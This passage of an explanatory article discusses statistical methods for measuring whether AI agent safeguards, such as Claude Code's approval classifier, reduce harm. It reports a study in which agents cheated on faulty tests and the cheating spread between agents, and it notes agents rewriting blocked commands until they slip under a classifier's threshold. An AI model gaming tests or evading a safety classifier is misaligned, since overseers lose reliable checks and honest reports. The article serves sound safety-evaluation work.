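One way around this is to study only sessions with a plan. The agent describes the work in some detail in the plan before the user chooses between automatic and manual approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, where automatic approval is available, the classifier by default also reviews shell commands during planning, so both groups normally have the same safeguard until the user chooses. But the results would apply only to people who use plans. A plan to "migrate the orders table" may also not mention whether anyone has a backup, and no model can recover that information if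 nobody wrote it down.

### Outcomes that the setting should not affect

An analyst can check for leftover confounding by examining an outcome that the treatment can't affect, such as broken wrists in the aspirin example. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a target trial emulation of liver cancer treatments, used knee osteoarthritis as its negative control outcome.

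According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the treatment must not affect the negative control outcome, and that outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% explained why the biases should be the same.

One candidate is Jiang and Colditz's measure of curiosity, which is how often an agent opens files it doesn't need. Under either approval setting, the agent can read files inside the project folder without review, so the setting shouldn't directly affect this measure. If the agent opens unneeded files more often in manual sessions, those sessions probably involve harder tasks or vaguer instructions.

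This control is weak on both conditions. Anthropic's documentation says automatic approval also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which might lead it to read more files. Reading unneeded files also has little to do with whether a database is live, so finding no difference would not rule out confounding by the stakes.

Harm before March 2026 is a better candidate, because automatic approval did not yet exist. If people who later adopted it already had half as many harmful sessions as people who didn't, the same difference after adoption would be little evidence of the safeguard's effect. But someone whose agent deleted a database in February might have stayed with manual approval for that reason, which would make past harm a cause of the choice. The analyst would also need records that link a user's sessions over several months, which privacy rules may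 prevent.

A negative control can hide bias or falsely suggest it. *Negative controls* warns that two opposing biases can cancel out and hide confounding, and that a difference between groups in the control outcome may come from measurement error instead. According to *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, only if other biases are secondary is such a difference evidence that one group's outcomes were easier to detect. The study may also find no difference because the control outcome is too rare. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. For the approval settings, the protocol could require the whole confidence interval for the ratio of control outcomes to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

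### When almost everyone uses the default

An analyst needs sessions of every kind under both automatic and manual approval, which is getting harder. By November 2026, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started with automatic approval if users had a recent version of Claude Code. Manual sessions now come mostly from people or organizations with a reason not to use that default. For example, organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

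Suppose 2% of 100,000 routine sessions use manual approval and the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000. The analyst can expect two harmful sessions among those 2,000, and each would count as 50 after weighting. If chance produced one or three instead, the estimated risk would fall or rise by half. Where there are no manual sessions, the estimate depends entirely on extrapolation from the statistical model. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* warns that this can be misleading.

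The usual remedy is to limit the study to kinds of work in which both settings are reasonably common, but this may exclude the production systems that matter most. The analyst could also use records from before August 2026, when people had to turn automatic approval on, but those records would be of an older classifier.

Another option is to emulate the reverse trial, which compares stopping a treatment with continuing it. For people who normally use automatic approval, this means comparing sessions in which they go back to manual approval with sessions in which they don't. This is also the choice that most users now face. But some of them turn automatic approval off because the work is dangerous, so confounding by the stakes would be severe.

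Technical failures might provide a fairer comparison. Anthropic can temporarily turn off automatic approval from its servers, and sessions that would have used it then start under manual approval. Their users didn't choose manual approval, although some may postpone delicate work when they notice the change. These periods may also be too short to include many harmful sessions.

### Safeguards and models that change

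New models and software versions can make one setting look safer because people used it later. In this invented example, the two settings are equally safe at any time, but a better agent model cuts the risk of harm from 0.4% in June to 0.1% in October.

| Invented data | Manual: harmful / all sessions | Automatic: harmful / all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| June | 320 / 80,000 (0.4%) | 80 / 20,000 (0.4%) |
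| October | 20 / 20,000 (0.1%) | 80 / 80,000 (0.1%) |
| Both months | 340 / 100,000 (0.34%) | 160 / 100,000 (0.16%) |

Over both months, automatic approval appears to cut the risk by more than half. The same problem arises in medical platform trials, which add new treatments partway through. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* explains that comparing a new treatment with patients who joined before it was available can bias the result if outcomes change over time. The remedy for agents is to compare sessions from the same week that used the same agent model.

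"Automatic approval" is still not a single treatment. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and rules since launch, and customers with recent software can now choose another model for it. A session may therefore have more than one potential outcome under what looks like the same treatment, just as a patient's outcome from the same operation may depend on the surgeon's skill. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes this problem in general terms.

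An analyst can estimate a separate effect for each version, but this divides the harmful sessions into smaller groups. Anthropic may also have replaced a version by the time there are enough data to evaluate it. Estimating an average effect across versions is more practical, and the average is still meaningful if the report gives the dates and the share of sessions that used each version. This average describes the safeguard as it was during the study, and the next version could be better or worse.

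### Agents that influence one another

The analysis so far assumes that the setting in one session doesn't affect the outcome of another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. He instructed them not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

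In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbors. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These comparisons could exaggerate the influence of teammates, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the next to do the same. Experiments in which Vaid controlled the contents of the record are more convincing. In the model he used most, a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. But models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test each time, so the effect may be smaller among Claude Code sessions.

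The influence was much stronger within a conversation than between conversations. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports treating the whole session as one unit. But separate sessions can influence each other through shared code, which is how the cheats spread in Vaid's teams.

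Blocking an action may not prevent this. When a reviewing agent rejected almost every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

When one session can affect another, comparing sessions can understate a safeguard's benefit. Suppose 2% of sessions under manual approval and 1% under automatic approval leave a dangerous script in a shared repository, and each script causes harm in one later session. Both the session that left the script and the one that ran it count as harmful. With 10,000 sessions under each setting, 200 manual and 100 automatic sessions leave scripts. If the 300 later harms are split equally between the two groups, the totals are 350 harmful sessions under manual approval (3.5%) and 250 under automatic approval (2.5%), a difference of one percentage point. But switching everyone from manual to automatic approval would lower the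 risk from 4% to 2%, which is twice the difference found by comparing sessions.

Vaccine researchers have the same problem. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes their usual solution, which is to assume that people influence each other within groups, such as communities, but not between them. *Causal Inference from Observational Studies with Clustered Interference* (2017) extends this approach to studies without random assignment. For agents, the groups could be repositories or companies, and the analyst would compare groups that mostly use automatic approval with groups that mostly use manual approval.

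This leaves far fewer units to compare, and companies differ in many ways besides their approval settings. The groups may not be separate either, since agents at different companies often use the same public code.

### Outcomes graded by a model

Nobody can read every session, so a model has to find the harmful ones. Small error rates matter a great deal when harm is rare. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful sessions, $s$ the share of harmful sessions that the model marks as harmful, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it marks by mistake. The share it marks in total is

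$$q=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the model catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 sessions is truly harmful, the model marks 0.59% of all sessions. If a better safeguard halves that risk, the model marks 0.54%. The safeguard would appear to prevent only about 8% of harm instead of half, because most of the marked sessions were harmless.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

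$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate of this kind, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the error rates. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction stays accurate when the share of positive cases differs between the test data and the real data, but it becomes unstable when the model is barely better than guessing. The difference $s-f$ averaged 0.41 when models judged which of two answers people preferred, but only 0.05 when they judged whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

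The correction is also impractical when harm is rare, even with a good model. In the example, an error of 0.05 percentage points in $f$ would shift the estimated risk by more than the safeguard's effect. To estimate $f$ that precisely, people would have to check about 76,000 harmless sessions.

Checking only the sessions that the model marks takes people much less work. In 100,000 sessions at the higher risk, they would read about 590, of which 90 are really harmful. This removes the false alarms, except any that the reviewers misjudge. The model still misses one harmful session in ten, but the ratio between the two settings remains correct if it misses the same share under both. Vaid's study used a similar procedure, with models as the reviewers. They checked every submission that an automatic detector had flagged, plus a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 22% of the flags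 were wrong.

The analyst can't safely assume that the model misses the same share of harm under each setting, because damage is easier to find when a user is there to complain. The analyst can test this by inserting transcripts with known harm under each setting and counting how many the model catches, though invented harm may be easier to recognize than real harm. Reviewers should also see transcripts with the approval prompts removed, so that they can't tell which setting was in use. Reviewers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that researchers who treat human labels as the truth measure how often the model agrees with people, not how often it is right.

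Jiang and Colditz had an easier outcome to measure, because probing occurs in 18% of tasks. A model that independently rated every task agreed with their scoring rules on probing 98.4% of the time, which is adequate for behavior that common. If harm occurred in 1 session in 1,000, the same rate of disagreement would produce 16 disagreements for every harmful session.

### How many sessions a rare harm requires

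For two groups of equal size with risks $p_1$ and $p_0$, the number of sessions needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a fall in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the study needs about 47,000 sessions per group. If both risks are a hundred times lower, it needs about 4.7 million.

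The number of harmful sessions is nearly the same in both cases, about 47 in one group and 24 in the other. Detecting a halving of risk takes about 70 harmful sessions in total, however rare they are. An analyst can therefore use the number of incidents in the records to estimate whether a study is feasible.

These figures assume equal groups and independent sessions. If only 2% of sessions use manual approval, the study in the first case still needs about 32,000 manual-approval sessions, or about 1.6 million sessions in total. Repeated sessions by the same user also provide less information than sessions by different users. If each user contributes 20 sessions under one setting and the correlation between outcomes within a user is 0.05, the required number per group rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 92,000. Weighting for confounders raises it further.

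Anthropic has published analyses of 400,000 to 500,000 Claude Code sessions, so it could probably study harms that occur once in 1,000 sessions. It would need about 20 times as many sessions to study harms that occur once in 100,000, and few other organizations could attempt either study.

Counting milder harms would reduce the number of sessions needed, but the effect on mild harm may not predict the effect on severe harm. Automatic approval could prevent more severe harm than manual approval but allow more small mistakes, because it lets most edits in the project folder through without review.

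## 2026: partly random assignment when no group can go unprotected

The case against randomizing agent safeguards is strongest for a holdout, a random group left without the safeguard. A holdout exposes users to harm and can attract attackers. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, point out that if Facebook exempted a random group of users from moderation, malicious users could exploit the gap to post harmful content. Similarly, someone who plants hidden instructions for agents could keep trying until they reached an unprotected session.

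Random assignment can answer many questions about safeguards without leaving anyone unprotected. If a company would accept either of two safeguards for routine work, it can choose between them at random. It can add an extra check to a random half of actions while every session keeps its usual safeguard. If it plans to give everyone a new default, it can choose at random which accounts get it first. Some sessions, including those where a contract requires human approval, would still have to stay out of such studies, and the results would not apply to them.

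A holdout isn't always needed, even to estimate the effect of a safeguard compared with no safeguard. Anthropic could randomly choose half of the users who already work with permission checks switched off, invite them to try automatic approval now, and invite the rest a month later. Nobody would lose protection they already had.

### A coin toss at every tool call

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomized an extra check many times within each session. Their main test was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles orders and accounts for the simulated customers of an online store. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as canceling an order, the software made a new random choice, with equal probability, between running it directly and sending it to a second model for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question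 for the customer. It had access to the store's policy and the conversation but couldn't query the store's database.

A review can change what the agent does next, so its effect depends partly on whether later proposals also get reviewed. Let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $H_t$ be everything on record when the agent makes proposal $t$, including the proposal itself. $Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the outcome if proposal $t$ gets a review and a rule $\pi$ decides about all later reviews, and $Y_t(0;\pi)$ is the outcome if it doesn't. The effect of a review after history $h$ is

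$$b(h;\pi)=E[\,Y_t(1;\pi)-Y_t(0;\pi)\mid H_t=h\,].$$

The average of this over all proposals of some kind $G$, such as order cancellations, is $\tau(G;\pi)$. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects. In the table, $g$ is the coin toss, $\pi_0$ is the rule "never review", $\pi_G$ is the rule "review every proposal in $G$ and nothing else", and $V(\pi)$ is the success rate when rule $\pi$ applies to the whole session.

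| Effect | Formula | What it measures for order cancellations | Needs a model of the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized continuation | $\tau(G;g)$ | Reviewing one cancellation, with coin tosses for later calls | No |
| No-treatment continuation | $\tau(G;\pi_0)$ | Reviewing one cancellation, with no reviews afterwards | Yes |
| Policy gain | $V(\pi_G)-V(\pi_0)$ | Reviewing every cancellation instead of never reviewing anything | Yes |

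The randomized-continuation effect needs no such model because the experiment itself followed the coin toss throughout. For each proposal, the analyst predicts the success rate with a review, $\hat m_1$, and without one, $\hat m_0$, then corrects the predictions using what happened. If $A$ is 1 for a reviewed proposal and $e$ is the probability of review, the score for that proposal is

$$\hat m_1-\hat m_0+\frac{A}{e}(Y-\hat m_1)-\frac{1-A}{1-e}(Y-\hat m_0),$$

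and the average score estimates the effect. Suppose the predictions are 0.7 and 0.6, but the true success rates are 0.8 with a review and 0.6 without. The predictions alone put the effect at 0.1. The correction adds another 0.1 on average, which gives the true effect of 0.2. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the experimenters know $e$ exactly. In deployment records, by contrast, the analyst has to estimate the probability of each safeguard and can get it wrong.

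The other two effects concern rules that the experiment hardly ever followed by chance. If the agent makes ten more proposals, only one session in 1,024 will have no further reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call failed. This is a structural nested mean model. Once they have fitted it, they can estimate the success rate under any rule from the sessions they already have:

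$$V(\pi)=E_g\Big[\,Y+\sum_t\{\pi(H_t)-A_t\}\,b(H_t;\pi)\Big].$$

The sum adds the estimated effect of each review the rule would have required but the coin toss didn't assign, and subtracts the effect of each review the rule would have skipped. If the model leaves out something that changes how useful a review is, the estimate can be wrong and its confidence interval too narrow.

To test the model, Sawarni and colleagues used it with data from 2,280 randomized sessions to predict the gains from nine review policies for one of their agents, GPT-5 nano. They then ran each policy directly in 456 further sessions. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval for eight. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because a success rate estimated from 456 sessions can be off by almost 5 percentage points either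 way.

Reviews helped more with some types of call than others. For GPT-5 nano, they clearly improved order cancellations and changes to the items in an order, but the result for payment method changes was inconclusive. For a second agent, Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, though it helped when the agent looked up account details.

The pattern was similar in ToolSandbox, where an agent does tasks on a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that convert a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). However, the study examined 49 groups of calls, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if reviews never made any difference. Sawarni and colleagues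 treat such results as candidates for testing in a separate trial that specifies its comparison in advance.

Both agents were small models, the customers and the phone were simulated, and the outcome measured was task success, not harm. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, or mistakes that are harder to spot. The design would still work for real tasks. Anthropic could, for example, take the file edits that normally bypass Claude Code's classifier, send a random half of them to it, and compare how the sessions ended. Each session would have at least as much protection as now. But a session has only one outcome even if a hundred of its edits are randomized, so measuring an effect on rare harm would take far more than 2,280 sessions.

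### Random assignment in live use

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, has shown that randomization is practical with real users. Since June 2026, it has published a ranking of agents based on people's own work, such as writing code or analyzing finances. For each session, Arena's software picks the agent's main model at random. A model's effect is the average outcome in sessions that used it, minus the average under a baseline mix of models, usually in equal shares. In one week, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions, and agents ran shell commands in 41% of them.

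Its ranking began with five measures of quality: whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained about the work, whether the agent carried out corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. Some of these depend on users choosing to respond. If people who get a poor model leave without clicking anything, the remaining ratings will make the model look better than it is, even though Arena assigned the models at random.

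None of the five measures counts damage, and there was initially little of it. When a user on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, asked how Arena prevented destructive actions, Arena replied that agents could act only inside a sandbox. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), however, users have been able to connect agents to outside services such as Gmail and Google Drive since late October. Earlier that month, Arena introduced an index of misbehavior based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models, which covers unauthorized actions such as deleting files without permission.

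Arena compares models, not safeguards, and people who visit a site that tests models probably expect some variation. A company whose staff rely on a coding agent every day might object if approval prompts appeared at random in some sessions and not others. Randomizing by account, so that each person keeps one setting for several weeks, would be less disruptive, but it would need more sessions because one person's sessions resemble each other.

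### When a default changes

Even when a company doesn't randomize, it may change a safeguard at different times for different users, for reasons unrelated to any one session. For example, automatic approval became the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except in accounts with a pinned default. Anthropic said other users who had chosen a different setting might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API still had to turn on automatic approval themselves, and Anthropic planned to change their default about a month later.

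Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of the new default by measuring how much the risk of harm changed after 14 August in the accounts that got it, then subtracting the change in the Enterprise accounts, which didn't. A before-and-after comparison in the first group alone would not isolate the effect, because models and users also change over time. Comparing the two groups only after that date would not isolate it either, because they do different work.

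| Invented data | Before 14 August | After 14 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions per 10,000, new default | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Harmful sessions per 10,000, Enterprise | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| Sessions under automatic approval, new default | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Sessions under automatic approval, Enterprise | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The estimated effect of the new default is −12 − (−3) = −9 harmful sessions per 10,000. Enterprise accounts' lower initial risk doesn't bias this estimate as long as the risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new default. An analyst can't test this assumption directly but can check whether the two risks moved in parallel over the preceding months.

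This figure is the effect of changing the default, which 40% of sessions ignored or didn't need. To estimate the effect of automatic approval itself, the analyst can treat the new default as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes which safeguard people use but affects harm in no other way. Let $Z$ be 1 for sessions that got the new default and 0 for the rest, and let $A$ be 1 for sessions under automatic approval. If the default were randomly assigned, the effect would be

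$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[A\mid Z=1]-E[A\mid Z=0]}.$$

The example uses differences in changes instead of these simple differences, which gives −9/0.60 = −15 harmful sessions per 10,000. Because a session can't benefit from the new default unless the default changed its setting, the whole reduction must have come from the 60% of sessions that moved from manual to automatic approval. The estimate applies only to those sessions, not to users who pinned manual approval, who may do the most dangerous work, or to early adopters who already used automatic approval. It also assumes that the announcement didn't lead anyone to switch from automatic to manual approval.

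New models could bias both calculations. Anthropic's tests from July covered Claude Fable 5, but by 9 September its successor, Fable 5.1, led Arena's agent ranking, according to Agent Community's *Trust, Standards, and the New Frontier* (2026). Suppose the new default had no effect on harm, but a better model arrived in the same weeks and halved the risk for everyone. The risk would fall from 40 to 20 per 10,000 in the accounts with the new default and from 30 to 15 in the Enterprise accounts. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the default prevented 5 harmful sessions per 10,000, and dividing by 0.60 would raise that to about 8.

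Comparing percentage changes would fix this example, because both risks fell by half. It would not help if Enterprise customers adopted the new model later than everyone else. The analyst could restrict the comparison to sessions that used the same model before and after the change, but people who stay with an old model may differ from those who switch.

Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier on the affected plans on 7 August, a week before the default changed. This is less of a problem, because a lower price probably affects harm mainly by encouraging people to use automatic approval. If adoption had already begun to rise that week, the ratio's numerator and denominator would both shrink, and the ratio would change little.

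A random rollout would deal with most of these difficulties. Anthropic could have switched a random half of the eligible accounts on 14 August and the other half in mid-September, a delay about as long as the one planned for Enterprise customers. New models would then have reached both halves at the same time, and the analyst would no longer need to assume that the two halves' risks would otherwise have moved in parallel. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would soon become the default in most other Claude apps, with Enterprise customers to be notified before their own switch. Anthropic could assign the dates of each of these switches at random.

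Relying on natural variation like this also requires a lot of data. Difference-in-differences would need about 120,000 sessions in each of the four cells (both groups, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the invented example. A trial that assigned the two settings directly would need about 24,000 sessions in each of two groups if automatic approval had the same effect on everyone.

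### Actions close to a classifier's threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a source of nearly random variation in Facebook's moderation system. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns their authors. Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost the same, but Facebook treats them differently. Regression discontinuity is the method of comparing what happens after the comments on each side.

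The threshold doesn't settle every case. Users can report a comment that scores too low for automatic deletion, and other systems can spare one that scores above the threshold. The study therefore divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold $t$ by the jump in the probability of deletion:

$$\frac{E[Y\mid \text{score just above }t]-E[Y\mid \text{score just below }t]}{\Pr[\text{deleted}\mid \text{score just above }t]-\Pr[\text{deleted}\mid \text{score just below }t]}.$$

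This is the instrumental variable ratio again, with the threshold as the instrument. Since few comments score almost exactly $t$, the analyst also has to include some further away. A wider range provides more data but makes the comments on the two sides less alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues started with comments within 0.05 of the threshold and gave more weight to the closest ones.

They analyzed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Among users with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. The reduction lasted for at least four weeks. These users also posted less in the first two weeks, but there was no clear difference after that. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also led to fewer violations by other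 people. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone's later behavior.

The study measured how often Facebook intervened, not how much harmful content people posted, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed. The results also apply only to comments near the deletion threshold. Far above it, there are no similar undeleted comments for comparison, so the study can't estimate the effect of deleting the worst threats. Because Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the threshold, the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

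The method could show whether blocking an agent's borderline actions reduces harm later in the session, which would help a company decide how strict to make its classifier. It would not measure the classifier's overall value, much of which may come from stopping clearly dangerous actions.

Claude Code's design raises two further difficulties. The classifier's fast filter outputs yes or no, so Anthropic would first have to record how close each decision was, for instance by logging the probability that the filter would output yes. The second stage also clears most false alarms, so few actions just above the filter's threshold may be blocked. If crossing the threshold raises the probability of a block by only 5 percentage points, the ratio's denominator is 0.05, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 20.

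An agent can also rewrite a blocked command until it passes. This leaves a cluster of persistent attempts just below the threshold, which are no longer comparable with the actions just above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used only each user's first comment near the threshold. An analyst could likewise use only the first borderline action in each session, and check whether suspiciously many of these fall just below the threshold.

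### Running a classifier silently

A company can also run a classifier on actions without acting on its output. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), an article by data scientists at companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this shadow evaluation. The new system and the current one process the same live inputs, but users see only the current one's results. Advertising researchers have long used a similar technique to record which ad a person would otherwise have seen.

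If a classifier ran silently in sessions under manual approval, both the user and the classifier would judge every request. Anthropic's study of paid testers made the same comparison in an artificial environment, but this one would use real commands with real stakes. Researchers could count the harmful actions that users approved but the classifier would have blocked, and the harmless ones it would have interrupted. As in the tester study, confounding could not explain any difference between the users' decisions and the classifier's.

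But the log doesn't record what would have happened after a block. Suppose users approve 100 harmful actions and the silent classifier marks 80 of them. If the agent would have done the same damage another way in a quarter of those 80 cases, blocking them would have prevented 60 harms, not 80. Each session also becomes uninformative once the user and the classifier first disagree, because the agent would have been in a different situation if the classifier had made the decision.

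Silent running also doesn't show how people behave under a different safeguard. Users might give an agent bigger tasks once the prompts disappear, or stop watching it. A company can silently run a classifier behind a human reviewer, but it can't silently test a prompt, because it has to show users the prompt to find out what they would decide.

Running a classifier silently also raises an ethical problem. If it detects that an agent is about to delete a production database and the company only logs the verdict, the company is knowingly letting the deletion happen. The company could have the classifier intervene when it assigns a very high probability to serious harm and stay silent otherwise, but the silent data would then cover only the less clear cases.

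### Checking an emulation against a small trial

A randomized study that is too small to measure severe harm can still test whether an emulation is accurate for milder harm. A company can then adapt BenchExCal, the procedure that Habibdoust and Song describe, and use the error it found for milder harm to correct its estimate for severe harm.

In this invented example, a company randomly assigns 40,000 routine sessions to manual or automatic approval. The outcome is mild harm, such as the loss of an hour's unsaved work. The company also has records of 400,000 sessions in which users chose their own setting, and it uses these to emulate the trial. The counts from the records are already adjusted for measured confounders.

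| Invented data | Manual: harmful / all sessions | Automatic: harmful / all sessions | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm, trial | 200 / 20,000 | 140 / 20,000 | 0.70 (0.56–0.87) |
| Mild harm, records | 2,000 / 200,000 | 1,000 / 200,000 | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |
| Severe harm, records | 100 / 200,000 | 40 / 200,000 | 0.40 (0.28–0.58) |

The trial would be expected to include only about 10 severe harms under manual approval, too few for a useful comparison. But it does show that the records exaggerate the benefit of automatic approval for mild harm. If they exaggerate it equally for severe harm, the corrected ratio is

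$$0.40\times\frac{0.70}{0.50}=0.56.$$

The correction adds the uncertainty of the trial and of the first emulation. If the errors are independent, the three variances add on the logarithmic scale, and the interval becomes 0.36 to 0.86. Automatic approval still appears to prevent severe harm, but the evidence is weaker than it seemed from the uncorrected interval. In a real analysis, weighting would widen the intervals further.

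But the bias may be worse for severe harm. If users choose manual approval mostly because a live system is at stake, a correction based on mild harm will be too small. The company can look for signs of this by comparing estimates from the trial and the records separately for mild and moderate harm. If the gap between the two estimates is wider for moderate harm, extending the correction to severe harm would be unsafe.

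A trial confined to routine sessions also can't validate an emulation for production work. Chou and colleagues make a similar point about a two-week coding-agent experiment that covers routine debugging, after which people start using the agent to migrate code. Reweighting can correct for tasks that are too rare in the experiment, but not for tasks that are absent from it. A company could extend the check somewhat by randomly assigning a small share of the less critical production sessions to automatic approval and the rest to manual approval.

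The check is most convincing if the analysts finish the emulation before they see the trial's result, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did for two of its drug trials. They should also decide beforehand how large a gap between the two results would make them abandon the records. If the ratio had been 1.10 in the trial and 0.50 in the emulation, the analysts could still calculate a corrected figure for severe harm, but it would be more sensible to conclude that the records lack an important confounder and to find out what it is. Any correction will also go out of date, because a new model or a changed default can alter who uses each setting and why. The company would therefore need to keep randomizing a small share of sessions and repeat the comparison.
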